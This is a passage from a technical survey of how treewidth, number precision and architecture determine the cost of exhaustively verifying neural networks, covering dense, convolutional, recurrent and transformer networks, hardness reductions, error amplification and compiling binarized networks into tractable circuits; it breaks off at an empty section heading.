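A small classifier of handwritten digits might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image, then two hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. It has 784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 weights, enough to classify more than 95% of test images correctly. The general bounds put its treewidth between 32 and 63. The upper bound also follows from a lemma in *A Knowledge Compilation Take on Binary Polynomial Optimization* (2023) about *modules*, sets of vertices that all have the same neighbours outside the set. Suppose a graph is divided into modules of at most m vertices each, and merging each module into a single vertex leaves a graph of treewidth k. Then the original treewidth is at most (k + 1)m − 1. Here each hidden layer is a module of 32 vertices, and each input and output is a module of its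 own. The merged graph is a tree, which has treewidth 1, so the bound is 2 × 32 − 1 = 63.

Even at the lower bound of 32, the largest table has 2^33 rows (about 9 billion) with one bit per value and 2^264 rows (about 10^79) with eight bits. The exact treewidth is 42. A bag can hold the 43 vertices that make up the first hidden layer, the ten outputs and one neuron of the second hidden layer, and the merging argument produces a complete graph on 43 vertices. At this treewidth, the largest table has 2^43 rows with one bit per value and 2^344 with eight.

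Many of these rows can never occur, because the first hidden layer determines everything after it. If the neurons are binary, a computer could go through all 2^32 settings of that layer and record the output for each, but it would still have to find out which settings the 784 pixels can produce. With eight bits per value, the layer has 2^256 settings, which is too many to go through.

### Wide layers between narrow ones

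Treewidth can be much smaller than the width of a network's widest layers. Suppose that layers of 10,000 neurons alternate with layers of 10. A bag can hold one neuron from a wide layer and both neighboring narrow layers, a total of 21 vertices, so the treewidth is only 20. In alternating networks like this, as Ganian and colleagues note, the treewidth is at most about twice the size of the narrow layers. The reason is easy to see if the neurons are binary. A narrow layer then has 1,024 settings, and each one determines all 10,000 values in the next layer and the ten values after that, so running this part of the network 1,024 times covers every case.

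Large language models also alternate between wider and narrower layers, but even the narrower layers are too wide for exhaustive analysis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer widths of their leading models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, represents each piece of text as 16,384 numbers. Its feed-forward layers expand these to 53,248 and then reduce them back to 16,384. One such block has a treewidth of at least 16,384. At one bit per value, its largest table for a single piece of text would have more than 10^4,900 rows.

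### Splitting a neuron's sum

The figures so far are for the network graph. In the constraint graph of the digit classifier, the 784 pixels and the first hidden layer form one clique of 816 vertices, so the treewidth is 815. Splitting each neuron's sum into partial sums breaks up this clique. For a neuron with inputs v₁ to vₘ, weights a₁ to aₘ and bias s₀, the partial sums are

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + aⱼvⱼ, for j = 1 to m.

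The neuron's output is then ReLU(sₘ).

Heckerman (2013), in *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference*, uses such chains in expert systems, where one effect often has many causes. When each cause has its own independent chance of triggering the effect, the chain reduces the work for n causes from about 2^n steps to about n. Heckerman warns that inference stays intractable when two effects share the same causes, because the two chains then form loops. This is too pessimistic for two effects, because an algorithm can move along both chains together, with bags that hold the two current sums, the next cause and one updated sum. Each neuron that shares the same inputs adds a running sum to the bag, so a fully connected layer of w neurons needs w sums at the same time.

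Merging each chain of partial sums back into its neuron recovers the network graph, which is thus a minor of the split graph. Splitting therefore can't bring the treewidth below that of the network graph. In the digit classifier, it comes very close to this limit. The algorithm reads the pixels one by one and updates 32 running sums. Once the first hidden layer is complete, it computes the second-layer neurons one at a time and adds each to ten running sums for the outputs. Bags of at most 44 variables are enough, so the treewidth falls from 815 to at most 43.

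The order of the additions affects the treewidth. Bienstock and Muñoz (2015), in *LP formulations for mixed-integer polynomial optimization problems*, describe a graph with k columns. Every odd column is a path of k vertices, and every even column is a single hub joined to all the vertices in the columns on either side. Its treewidth is 3. If we split each hub into a chain with one copy per row, each joined to its neighbours on the left and right, the result is like a k by k grid and the treewidth rises to k. If we first split each hub into a left half and a right half, and then split the halves into chains, the treewidth stays at 3. Bienstock and Muñoz prove that, given a tree decomposition of width Z, we can always split the vertices in an order that follows it, so that no vertex has more than three neighbours and the width is at most 2Z + 1. When we turn the result into a constraint graph,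 the bound grows by a further factor that depends on the number of variables and constraints at each vertex.

When a neuron's inputs lie in different branches of the tree, an algorithm may need the neuron's value before it has finished summing those inputs. Ganian and colleagues handle this by storing, for each neuron in a bag, the total input from the part of the tree already processed and the total assumed to come from the rest. When the neuron leaves the bag, the algorithm checks that the assumed remaining input is zero.

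### The price in bits

If a neuron's inputs have b bits and its weights have c bits, a running sum of m products needs about b + c + log₂ m bits. For 784 eight-bit pixels with eight-bit weights, that is 26 bits. With binary pixels and weights of +1 or −1, a sum has 785 possible values and needs 10 bits.

The same quantity appears in a result on integer linear programs, which are problems of finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. *Solving Integer Linear Programs with a Small Number of Global Variables* (2017) restates a bound in which the running time grows as (cΔn)^ω, where c is the largest coefficient, Δ the largest value of a variable, n the number of variables, and ω the treewidth of the graph that links each constraint to its variables. The product cΔn is about the largest value a sum can reach. So a single neuron with long enough weights can take too long to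 analyze. With 100 binary inputs and 100-bit weights, its sum may have 2^100 different values.

In the binary digit classifier, the 32 running sums of the first layer have 785^32 joint settings, about 4 × 10^92. This is far fewer than the 10^236 possible images, but still far too many for any computer to enumerate. The first layer's bags are smaller than those of later layers, but its variables need more bits, so it takes the most computation to analyze.

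A neuron that only compares its sum with a threshold can use fewer of these bits. In *Projection-width as a structural parameter for discrete separable optimization*, Del Pia (2025) shifts the terms so that none is negative, then stops counting at the threshold. A neuron that switches on when at least three of 784 pixels are on needs only the values 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more". Negative weights reduce the benefit. If half the weights are +1 and half are −1, the shift raises the threshold from 3 to 395, which leaves 396 of the 785 values.

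Del Pia's *projection-width* is the number of combinations of capped sums that assignments on one side of a cut can produce, measured at the worst cut in the best decomposition. Optimising and counting take time proportional to the cube of this number, times a polynomial in the size of the problem. If all 32 neurons had the same weights, their sums would always agree, and there would be at most 785 combinations at any stage of reading the pixels instead of 785^32. Treewidth doesn't reflect such savings, because it depends only on which connections exist.

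### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. With a 3 by 3 filter, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. The filter may have only nine weights, but the network graph has a separate edge for each use of each weight.

If two successive layers each have one neuron per position of an n by n image, merging each neuron with the one directly above it gives vertices that are joined to their neighbours in the image. The merged graph therefore contains an n by n grid, so the treewidth is at least n. Real networks have several neurons, called channels, at each position. With c channels in both layers, merging replaces each vertex of the grid with a group of c vertices, all joined to one another and to those in neighbouring groups. Hitting every set in the grid's bramble then takes c(n + 1) vertices instead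 of n + 1, because a set is hit only if all c vertices in one of its groups are chosen. The treewidth is therefore at least c(n + 1) − 1.

The image classifier with 138 million parameters in the 2025 verification competition, VGG-16, has five blocks of convolutional layers. Between most blocks it halves the side of the image and doubles the number of channels, which leaves the bound almost unchanged:

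| Image side n | Channels c | Treewidth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 64 | 14,399 |
| 112 | 128 | 14,463 |
| 56 | 256 | 14,591 |
| 28 | 512 | 14,847 |
| 14 | 512 | 7,679 |

We can get an upper bound by sweeping across the image with bags that hold two adjacent columns of every layer. With L convolutional layers on images of the same size, each bag has 2nc(L + 1) vertices. The treewidth of a shallow network therefore grows with the side of the image rather than the number of pixels. A deep network is more like a three-dimensional grid, and its treewidth grows with depth until bags of two whole layers, which have 2n²c vertices, are smaller.

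A convolutional network that reads a one-dimensional signal, such as sound, is much easier to decompose. Each bag needs only two adjacent positions from every layer, so the width is at most 2c(L + 1) − 1, regardless of the signal's length.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, computing a *state* of s numbers from the previous state and the new input. Its unrolled graph has a copy of the state for every time step. If the update is fully connected, these copies are connected like the layers of a deep network, so the treewidth is at most 2s − 1, and exactly 2s − 1 when there are at least four steps. If the network has several recurrent layers, s is the total number of state neurons across them.

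The length of the sequence affects only the number of bags. Ten binary state neurons have 1,024 possible settings. If the network reads one bit per step, an algorithm can follow every setting through a million steps with about two billion updates, and so cover all 2^1,000,000 possible sequences. But the number of updates grows exponentially with the size of the state, and 1,000 binary neurons have 2^1,000 settings.

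### Transformers

Current language models are mostly *transformers*. They read text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and do not have to compress everything they have read into a fixed state. Instead, each position can look back at all the earlier ones through *attention heads*. A head computes three vectors at every position t: a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. Its output at t is a weighted average of the values so far:

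outputₜ = Σ exp(qₜ · kₛ) vₛ / Σ exp(qₜ · kₛ), where both sums run over all s ≤ t.

*Longer Attention Span* (2025) treats attention as a graph whose vertices are tokens, with an edge wherever one token may attend to another. If every token may attend to all earlier ones, this graph is complete. The unrolled graph also has a vertex for each score qₜ · kₛ, connected to the query at t and the key at s. In a context of n tokens, every query in the second half is connected through a score to every key in the first half. These connections form a complete bipartite graph with n/2 vertices on each side and an extra vertex in the middle of each edge. The extra vertices do not change the bipartite graph's treewidth of n/2, so the unrolled graph has treewidth at least n/2.

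The argument holds however sparse the weights are, as long as each query and each key has at least one active number. For a context of 100,000 tokens, the treewidth is at least 50,000. If the query and the key at each position depend on the same token, we can merge them, which gives a complete graph on all n positions and raises the bound to n − 1.

Splitting removed the large clique that a neuron's sum produced, but it doesn't remove the one that attention produces, because the weight exp(qₜ · kₛ) depends on a query that the model computes only later. There is therefore no single total to carry forward. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) expands the exponential as an infinite series, which gives a separate running sum for each term. For keys of dimension d and values of dimension e, the state for the nth term has dⁿ × e numbers. With d = e = 64, the terms up to the third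 already need about 17 million numbers, and stopping there makes the result approximate.

Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, prove a memory limit that doesn't depend on how one draws the graph. If d grows at least as fast as log n, any algorithm that generates tokens with attention needs memory proportional to nd in general, so no summary of the past can be much smaller than the full list of keys and values. For smaller d, their lower bound is proportional to d × e^d (where e ≈ 2.718), which doesn't grow with n.

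Heads with very short keys can therefore avoid the n/2 bound if we rewrite the computation. If each key can take only K values, it is enough to keep, for each possible key, a running count of the tokens that had it and a running total of their value vectors. One-bit keys require two counts and two totals. A key consisting of one eight-bit number requires 256 of each, and every further eight-bit number multiplies this by 256.

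A head is simpler still if its query qₜ is the same vector q at every position and for every input, because the weight exp(q · kₛ) then depends only on position s. The model can keep running sums of exp(q · kₛ)vₛ and exp(q · kₛ), and divide the first by the second to get the output. Each position is then linked only to the sums before it, as in a recurrent network, so the head adds e + 1 numbers to the state for a context of any length. Each sum needs about log₂ n extra bits, or 17 for 100,000 tokens. One example is a head that averages all earlier tokens.

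Changing the architecture can achieve something similar for queries that vary. *A Cheap Linear Attention Mechanism with Fast Lookups and Fixed-Size Representations* (de Brébisson and Vincent, 2016) removes the exponential and its normalisation. The query then multiplies a single running sum of products of keys and values, which has d × e entries, or 4,096 when both dimensions are 64. On a question-answering task, this mechanism was more accurate than no attention but less accurate than standard attention. Alternatively, each token can attend only to the W tokens before it. The graph between tokens then has treewidth W, but the bags of the unrolled graph must hold the keys and values of about W positions in every layer, so a window of even 100 tokens is too wide for an exhaustive table.

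## Is low treewidth enough when a network computes with real numbers?

Low treewidth is not enough if neurons can hold arbitrary real numbers, because verification remains NP-complete even when the network graph has treewidth 2. The largest table has 2^(b(k+1)) rows, where k is the treewidth and b is the number of bits per value, so a small k does not keep the table small when b can grow with the size of the problem.

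### Subset sum with one hidden layer

A network with a single hidden layer is enough to prove this. In the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-complete, we have positive whole numbers a₁ to aₙ and a target T, and we want to know whether some of the numbers add up to exactly T. To turn this into a question about a network, we give each number aᵢ one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

pᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) and qᵢ = ReLU(2xᵢ − 1).

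The network has two outputs,

y = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) and z = Σ aᵢpᵢ,

and the forbidden output is y = 0 together with z = T.

For inputs between 0 and 1, pᵢ equals xᵢ. The difference pᵢ − qᵢ is xᵢ up to ½ and 1 − xᵢ after that, so it is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. These distances are never negative, so y is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. In that case, z is the sum of the numbers whose input is 1. The forbidden output is therefore possible exactly when some subset adds up to T. For example, no subset of 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 7. Setting all three inputs to ½ makes z equal to 7, but y is then 1.5.

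For each i, the bags {y, z, pᵢ}, {y, pᵢ, xᵢ} and {y, xᵢ, qᵢ} cover all the edges of the network graph that involve pᵢ, xᵢ or qᵢ, and we can connect the groups for different i by joining their bags {y, z, pᵢ} in a path. Each bag has three vertices, so the treewidth is 2. If we add up the outputs one term at a time, bags of four variables are enough for the constraint graph, so its treewidth is at most 3.

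The difficulty arises because the junction tree algorithm has to track every possible value of the running total for z separately. The reduction proves that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general unless P = NP, but the reduction requires large weights. When the numbers are small, an algorithm that keeps a table of the totals reached so far solves subset sum in about n × T steps. In the hard cases, the length of the weights in bits grows with the number of inputs.

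### Networks four neurons wide

A deep network can be hard to verify even if it has only one input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez and colleagues) studies networks that take a single real number between 0 and 1 and have many layers, each with only a few neurons. The difficulty depends on the layer width and on which inputs are considered. The "encodings" in the table are 2^n inputs, each representing one way to set n true-or-false variables.

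| Layer width | Only encodings as inputs | Every input from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A network of layer width 1 is easy because each layer applies a monotone function, ReLU(ah + b), to a single number h, and a chain of monotone functions is also monotone. The inputs that produce any given output therefore form a single interval. With L layers, the network has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces.

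For the hard cases, the proof translates 3-SAT into a network. The single input x holds the values of all n variables as digits in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, the four encodings are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions. In the base-4 code, encodings that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The network can use the gap in between to climb from one value to the other:

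lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − ½) − 8·ReLU(x − ¾).

This gives the first digit of every encoding. The expression 4x − lead(x) removes that digit and shifts the others one place to the left. For x = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4, the first digit is 1 and the remainder is ¾, or 0.3 in base 4.

The network checks the formula one clause at a time, using a second number p as a flag. At the start of each clause, it replaces p with ¾ + p/4. It then reads the digits of x in turn and subtracts ¾ from p at the first variable whose value satisfies the clause. Each digit moves to the end of x after use, so x returns to its original value by the end of the clause. After the last clause, p is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Storing x and p takes two neurons per layer, and the calculations need one more, so the layer width is 3.

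The other exhaustive questions are just as hard at this width when the inputs are restricted to the encodings. Counting the encodings that give output 0 is #P-complete. A small addition makes the network output the number of unsatisfied clauses, and even estimating the smallest output to within about a sixteenth of the total number of clauses is then NP-hard.

A verifier has to consider every real number between 0 and 1, however, and most of them are not encodings. At x = 5/8, for example, lead(x) is 2, which would make the variable half true and half false. Bournez and colleagues add a detector for such inputs, based on a function F:

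- if the first base-4 digit of x is 1 or 3, F removes it;
- if the first digit is 0 or 2, F(x) is 1.

Since F(1) is also 1, an input with an invalid digit reaches 1 and stays there once that digit comes to the front. After n applications, the result is 0 at the 2^n encodings and nowhere else. A very small piece of network, repeated n times, can therefore pick out exponentially many points.

F jumps at ¼ and ¾, so the network uses a continuous version that falls from 1 to 0 over a short interval of length ε just before each jump. This creates extra zeros, but each lies within ε of an encoding with n digits or fewer. Another part of the network fills in any missing digits with 1s, so these inputs also stand for a proper assignment. A fourth neuron carries the detector's result to the end, where the network adds it to the number of unsatisfied clauses. If the formula has a solution, some input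 gives an output of 0; otherwise, every input gives an output of at least ½.

With four neurons per layer, the constraint graph has treewidth at most 7, because each bag in a tree decomposition can consist of two adjacent layers. It remains open whether counting is also #P-complete over the whole interval, because the step that fills in digits can map several inputs to the same assignment.

### Running a narrow network in a loop

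Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, repeatedly feed the four outputs of such a network back in as its inputs. They prove that a network of layer width 4 can simulate any Turing machine this way. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. One number holds the part of the tape to the left of the machine's head, in the same base-4 code. Another holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. The network moves the head by shifting a digit from one of these numbers to the other. A third number provides working space.

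The fourth number is an error flag. At every step, the network replaces it with the larger of its old value and a measure of error, which is 0 only if the state is valid and the next digits are 1 or 3. The flag never decreases, so it cannot end at 0 if the network reads an invalid digit. This makes it possible to ask whether any point in a box of starting points can reach a target region within T steps, even though most points in the box encode nothing. The same kind of question arises for a neural network that controls a vehicle, where each output affects the network's next input.

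How hard this is depends on the time limit:

- If T is written in unary, as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is written in ordinary binary notation, so that a limit of a million takes only 20 digits, the problem is complete for NEXP. This class is like NP but allows exponentially long certificates, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.
- If there is no time limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

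The constraint version of the unrolled graph has treewidth at most 7 in all three cases. If the four numbers had eight bits each, the network would have only 2^32 possible states, about four billion. A computer could run the network from each state until it reached the target or repeated a state. This would settle the question even if the network had no time limit for reaching the target.

### Messages with exponentially many pieces

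The five steps of the junction tree algorithm still make sense for real numbers, but each message is now a function of the real variables that two bags share, rather than a finite table. For a ReLU network, this function may be a list of intervals or a graph made of straight pieces, which a computer can store exactly. But the number of pieces can double from one bag to the next.

The *tent map* is a simple example. It equals 2x for x up to ½ and 2 − 2x from there to 1, so its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two neurons can compute it:

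τ(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

Applying the map twice turns each half of the original tent into a complete tent, which makes four straight pieces. After n applications there are 2^n pieces, with slopes of 2^n and −2^n. The network needs only 2n neurons, and its constraint graph has treewidth 2 if we include the value after each application as a variable. As Bournez and colleagues mention, zigzag functions like this one, computed by networks two neurons wide, are the classic examples of functions that deep networks can compute with far fewer neurons than shallow ones.

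Suppose we want to know which inputs give an output of at least 1/2. After one application, they are the inputs from 1/4 to 3/4. After two, they are the inputs from 1/8 to 3/8 and from 5/8 to 7/8. After n applications, they form 2^(n−1) separate intervals, so with n = 50 the message that reaches the input must list about 5.6 × 10^14 intervals.

In this example, we could avoid the problem by passing messages in the other direction, because the set of values that can reach the output is always the whole interval from 0 to 1, which is easy to store. But this fails when two long branches read the same input x and the property concerns both of their outputs. Wherever we put the root, at least one branch has to send a message about x to the rest of the tree, and that message can contain exponentially many intervals.

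Limiting the number of bits also limits the size of the message, because a variable with b bits has only 2^b values. The tent map uses up one binary digit at every step, so repeating it produces the long zigzag only if the values have enough digits. For example, if x is any multiple of 1/256, the result is a whole number after eight applications and 0 after nine.

### Hardness with short numbers

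All these constructions need extremely long numbers, whereas actual networks store each value in 32 bits or fewer. But a theorem by Froese and colleagues shows that long numbers are not the only source of difficulty.

Under the exponential time hypothesis, the running time must include a power of N, the size of the network in bits, whose exponent grows no more slowly than the number of inputs d. This theorem applies even to networks with one hidden layer and one output, when the question is only whether any input makes the output positive.

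These networks have treewidth at most d + 1, since each bag can hold the d inputs, the output and one hidden neuron. If we split the output into partial sums, each bag of the constraint graph needs only the d inputs, one hidden neuron and two partial sums, so its treewidth is at most d + 2. An algorithm that was fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth would also be fixed-parameter tractable in d. The theorem rules this out under the same assumption, so for real-valued networks the treewidth has to stay in the exponent of N.

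The proof starts from a graph whose nodes have d different colours. The task is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are joined by an edge. Each node gets a whole number, and the numbers come from a *Sidon set*, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 is an example. The network has one input per colour, and its output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1:

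- an input produces a spike when it equals the number of a node with its colour;
- two inputs produce a spike when their sum equals the sum for an edge between nodes of those two colours.

Suppose the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue nodes have 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 and 4. The inputs 2 and 4 give an output of 3, one for each node and one for the edge. The inputs 1 and 4 give only 2, because no edge has the sum 5. In general, the output can reach d + d(d − 1)/2 exactly when the graph has a suitable set of nodes. Otherwise it is at least 1 lower for every input, including fractions. Subtracting a constant then ensures that the output can be positive only when such a set exists.

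The weights in this network are small. Each spike takes three neurons, with slopes between 4 and 16. The numbers in the Sidon set grow no faster than the cube of the number of nodes, up to a constant factor, so a graph with 1,000 nodes needs inputs of only about 30 bits. The inputs that give the highest output are whole numbers, so the problem is just as hard if we allow only whole-number inputs. Every neuron's value is then a whole number too, with a length in bits proportional to log N. Allowing a small error in the output doesn't make the problem easier either, since the gap between the two cases is 1.

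This agrees with the size of the junction tree tables. If b = c × log₂ N, then 2^(b(k+1)) is N^(c(k+1)). This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k, and the theorem implies that no algorithm can remove k from it in general. So for exhaustive analysis to be fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth, the length of the numbers has to stay fixed, or grow more slowly than log N, as the network gets larger.

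When the number of inputs, d, is very small, it is still practical to enumerate by brute force the regions where the network is linear. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has at most 500,501 such regions with two inputs, but the limit rises to about 3 × 10^23 with ten.

### How much precision an approximate answer needs

For many purposes it would be enough to know the largest output to within, say, 0.01. Low treewidth can help us compute it that precisely, depending on how much the network amplifies small errors.

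One approach is to treat verification as a polynomial optimisation problem with the same constraint graph, since v = ReLU(u) is equivalent to the three polynomial conditions v ≥ 0, v ≥ u and v(v − u) = 0. *LP approximations to mixed-integer polynomial optimization problems* (2015), also by Bienstock and Muñoz, approximates such problems by linear programmes when the treewidth is low. For problems in which every variable is 0 or 1, it describes earlier linear programmes whose number of variables grows as n^(k+2). With n = 1,000 and k = 3, that is about 10^15 variables, while junction tree tables for the same problem have about 16,000 rows in total.

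We can estimate how much computation continuous variables require by rounding them. If every value lies between 0 and 1 and we keep b binary digits, the error in each value is at most ε = 2^−b and a table has (1/ε)^(k+1) rows. The amount of computation is still proportional to the number of variables, but halving the error multiplies it by 2^(k+1).

The error that matters is the one in the final output, and this can be far larger than ε. Let L be the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron. An error in one layer can then grow by a factor of up to L in the next, where rounding adds another ε. If we also round the inputs, the total error after D layers is at most

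ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^D).

The table below gives the number of bits that guarantee a final error of at most 0.01, and the resulting number of rows when the treewidth is 2.

| L | Bits, 20 layers | Rows, 20 layers | Bits, 100 layers | Rows, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2^36 | 14 | 2^42 |
| 2 | 28 | 2^84 | 108 | 2^324 |
| 4 | 48 | 2^144 | 208 | 2^624 |

When L is 1, a large computer could do the analysis, at least for 20 layers. The analysis would also prove a bound on the original network's output. If the tables show that the rounded network never outputs more than 0.90, then the original network never outputs more than 0.91 for any real input. When L is 2 or more, the number of bits grows in proportion to the depth, so the number of rows grows exponentially.

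The hard constructions amplify errors strongly. The tent map doubles them at every step, and removing a base-4 digit multiplies them by 4. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 base-4 digits. On ordinary hardware, the simulated Turing machine would therefore have a tape of only about 26 cells on either side of its head. The detector in *Fractal Gadgets* needs even more precision. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, its steep intervals have length

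ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2).

With 10 variables and 40 clauses, this is 2^−4,924, although trying 1,024 assignments would solve such a formula. In the subset sum network, if we accept values of y and z that are off by up to η, the inputs can differ from 0 or 1 by a total of η. This can change z by η times the largest weight, so the reduction works only if η is less than about 1 divided by that weight. For 100-bit weights, η must be less than about 2^−100.

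Allowing a tolerance in the output alone doesn't make narrow networks easy to verify. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues define a robust version of verification with a tolerance δ. The answer must be yes if some input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region, and no if every output stays more than 2δ away from it. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this version is NP-complete at layer width 6 for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and most other common smooth activations. Four neurons per layer copy four numbers forward, and the other two imitate a ReLU.

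The paper gives only a one-line argument for its claim that the problem is hard for a fixed δ that doesn't shrink as the network grows. The construction in *Fractal Gadgets* supports this claim for ReLU networks, since its smallest output is either 0 or at least ½. A variant widens the gap, making it NP-hard to tell a smallest output of 0 from one of nearly m/8.

But this tolerance applies only to the final result, and the values inside the network must still be very precise. To check a proposed input over T steps, Bournez and colleagues allow an error of δ/(4T × L^T) per step, where L now measures how much one step can amplify an error. When L is greater than 1, this again requires a number of bits proportional to T. The robust theorem therefore does not imply that verification is hard for narrow networks that round every neuron's value to a fixed number of bits.

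The paper leaves open what happens if a network never increases the distance between two states, a condition that some architectures enforce. Bournez and colleagues expect verification over many steps to become easier under this condition. Their construction can't satisfy it, because it has to multiply by 4 to read each new digit. The condition is restrictive, though, since a neuron with 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1 has L = 10, and at that rate an error in a single value could grow by a factor of 10^20 over 20 layers.

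## What becomes tractable when values take only a few bits?

If every neuron's value fits into a fixed number of bits b, the messages between bags are finite tables again, and a small enough treewidth k makes exhaustive analysis feasible. How small k must be depends on the number format. For each format, the table shows the number of rows for the largest bag, 2^(b(k+1)), and the highest treewidth that keeps this number within 2^36, about 70 billion.

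| Format of each value | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 | Highest k within 2^36 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (1 bit) | 64 | 2,048 | 2 million | 2 × 10^12 | 35 |
| Ternary (1.58 bits) | 729 | 177,147 | 10^10 | 4 × 10^19 | 21 |
| 4 bits | 17 million | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^49 | 8 |
| 8 bits | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^50 | 5 × 10^98 | 3 |

A binary network of treewidth 20 needs about 2 million rows per table, which any laptop can hold. With 8-bit values, the same treewidth gives 2^168 rows, and even a treewidth of 5 gives about 3 × 10^14 rows, or 280 terabytes at one byte per row.

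### Weights, values and sums

In this formula, b is the number of bits in a neuron's value, but a format's name often describes only the weights. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with 4- to 8-bit weights that do all their arithmetic in floating point. With 32-bit values, just two neurons have 2^64 joint settings. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 language models have ternary weights, but their neuron values have 8 bits, so they belong in the last row of the table. The first row applies to *binarized* networks, whose weights and neuron values are all +1 or −1.

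Even in a binarized network, the sum inside a neuron takes more bits than its output. How much of that sum an algorithm must remember depends on the kind of constraint, and de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang (2025), in *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF*, work out how many states each kind can be in once some of its variables have values:

- An OR of any number of variables has two states, satisfied and not yet satisfied.
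- A parity check also has two, odd and even.
- "At least t of n variables are 1" has up to about t or n − t states, whichever is smaller.
- A weighted sum compared with a threshold has up to 2W + 1, if the weights are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W.

The counting algorithm takes time proportional to w^(2k), where w is the largest number of states and k is the treewidth of the graph that joins each constraint to its variables. For a neural network, this treewidth is at most about twice that of the network graph. A network of OR gates and a network of neurons that switch on when 50 of their 100 inputs are on both send only one bit along each connection. But with k = 5, the factor is 2^10, or about a thousand, for the OR gates and about 50^10, or 10^17, for the other network.

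### Compiling a network into a tractable circuit

A network with binary inputs and values computes a Boolean function. *Knowledge compilation* aims to rewrite such a function once, which may take a lot of computation, in a form that makes later questions about it quick to answer. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) describes knowledge compilation as providing compact formats for Boolean functions that allow efficient operations such as counting.

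Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron with binary inputs A, B and C that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. This is a majority vote of A, B and "not C". One Boolean circuit for it is

(¬C ∧ (A ∨ (¬A ∧ B))) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B).

The circuit has two useful properties:

- *Decomposability* means that the branches entering an AND gate have no variables in common.
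- *Determinism* means that the branches entering an OR gate are never true at the same time.

A circuit that has both properties and applies NOT only to single variables is a *d-DNNF* (deterministic decomposable negation normal form). To find the share of input settings that make it true, we replace each variable and each negated variable with ½, multiply at every AND and add at every OR. For the neuron this gives ½ × (½ + ¼) + ⅛ = ½, so the output is 1 for four of the eight settings.

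Both properties are necessary for this. With A ∨ B in place of A ∨ (¬A ∧ B), the gate would give ½ + ½ = 1 instead of ¾, because the sum counts the setting with both inputs on twice. The expression (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C) is not decomposable. Each half is true with probability ¾, so multiplying them gives 9/16, but the whole expression is true with probability 5/8.

The junction tree algorithm relies on determinism when it adds the counts of merged rows and on decomposability when it multiplies the counts of two branches. A d-DNNF keeps these additions and multiplications as gates, so we can rerun them with other numbers, such as different input probabilities.

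Two stricter forms of d-DNNF are common. An *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD) tests the variables one at a time in a fixed order, and merges any two points from which the rest of the computation is the same. A *sentential decision diagram* (SDD) branches on groups of variables arranged in a tree, so it can be exponentially smaller than any OBDD for the same function. Diagrams in either form are easier to combine than general d-DNNFs, but they can be much larger.

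*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to explain the decisions of different classifiers with binary inputs. The decision diagrams it considers may test the variables in any order, but each variable at most once on any path.

| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
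| Can changing at most r inputs flip the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Are there r inputs that settle the output? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give 1? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if any NP question could be answered in a single step. The third row shows that compilation does not make every question easy. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the diagram, which may be exponential in the size of the network.

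### What low treewidth guarantees

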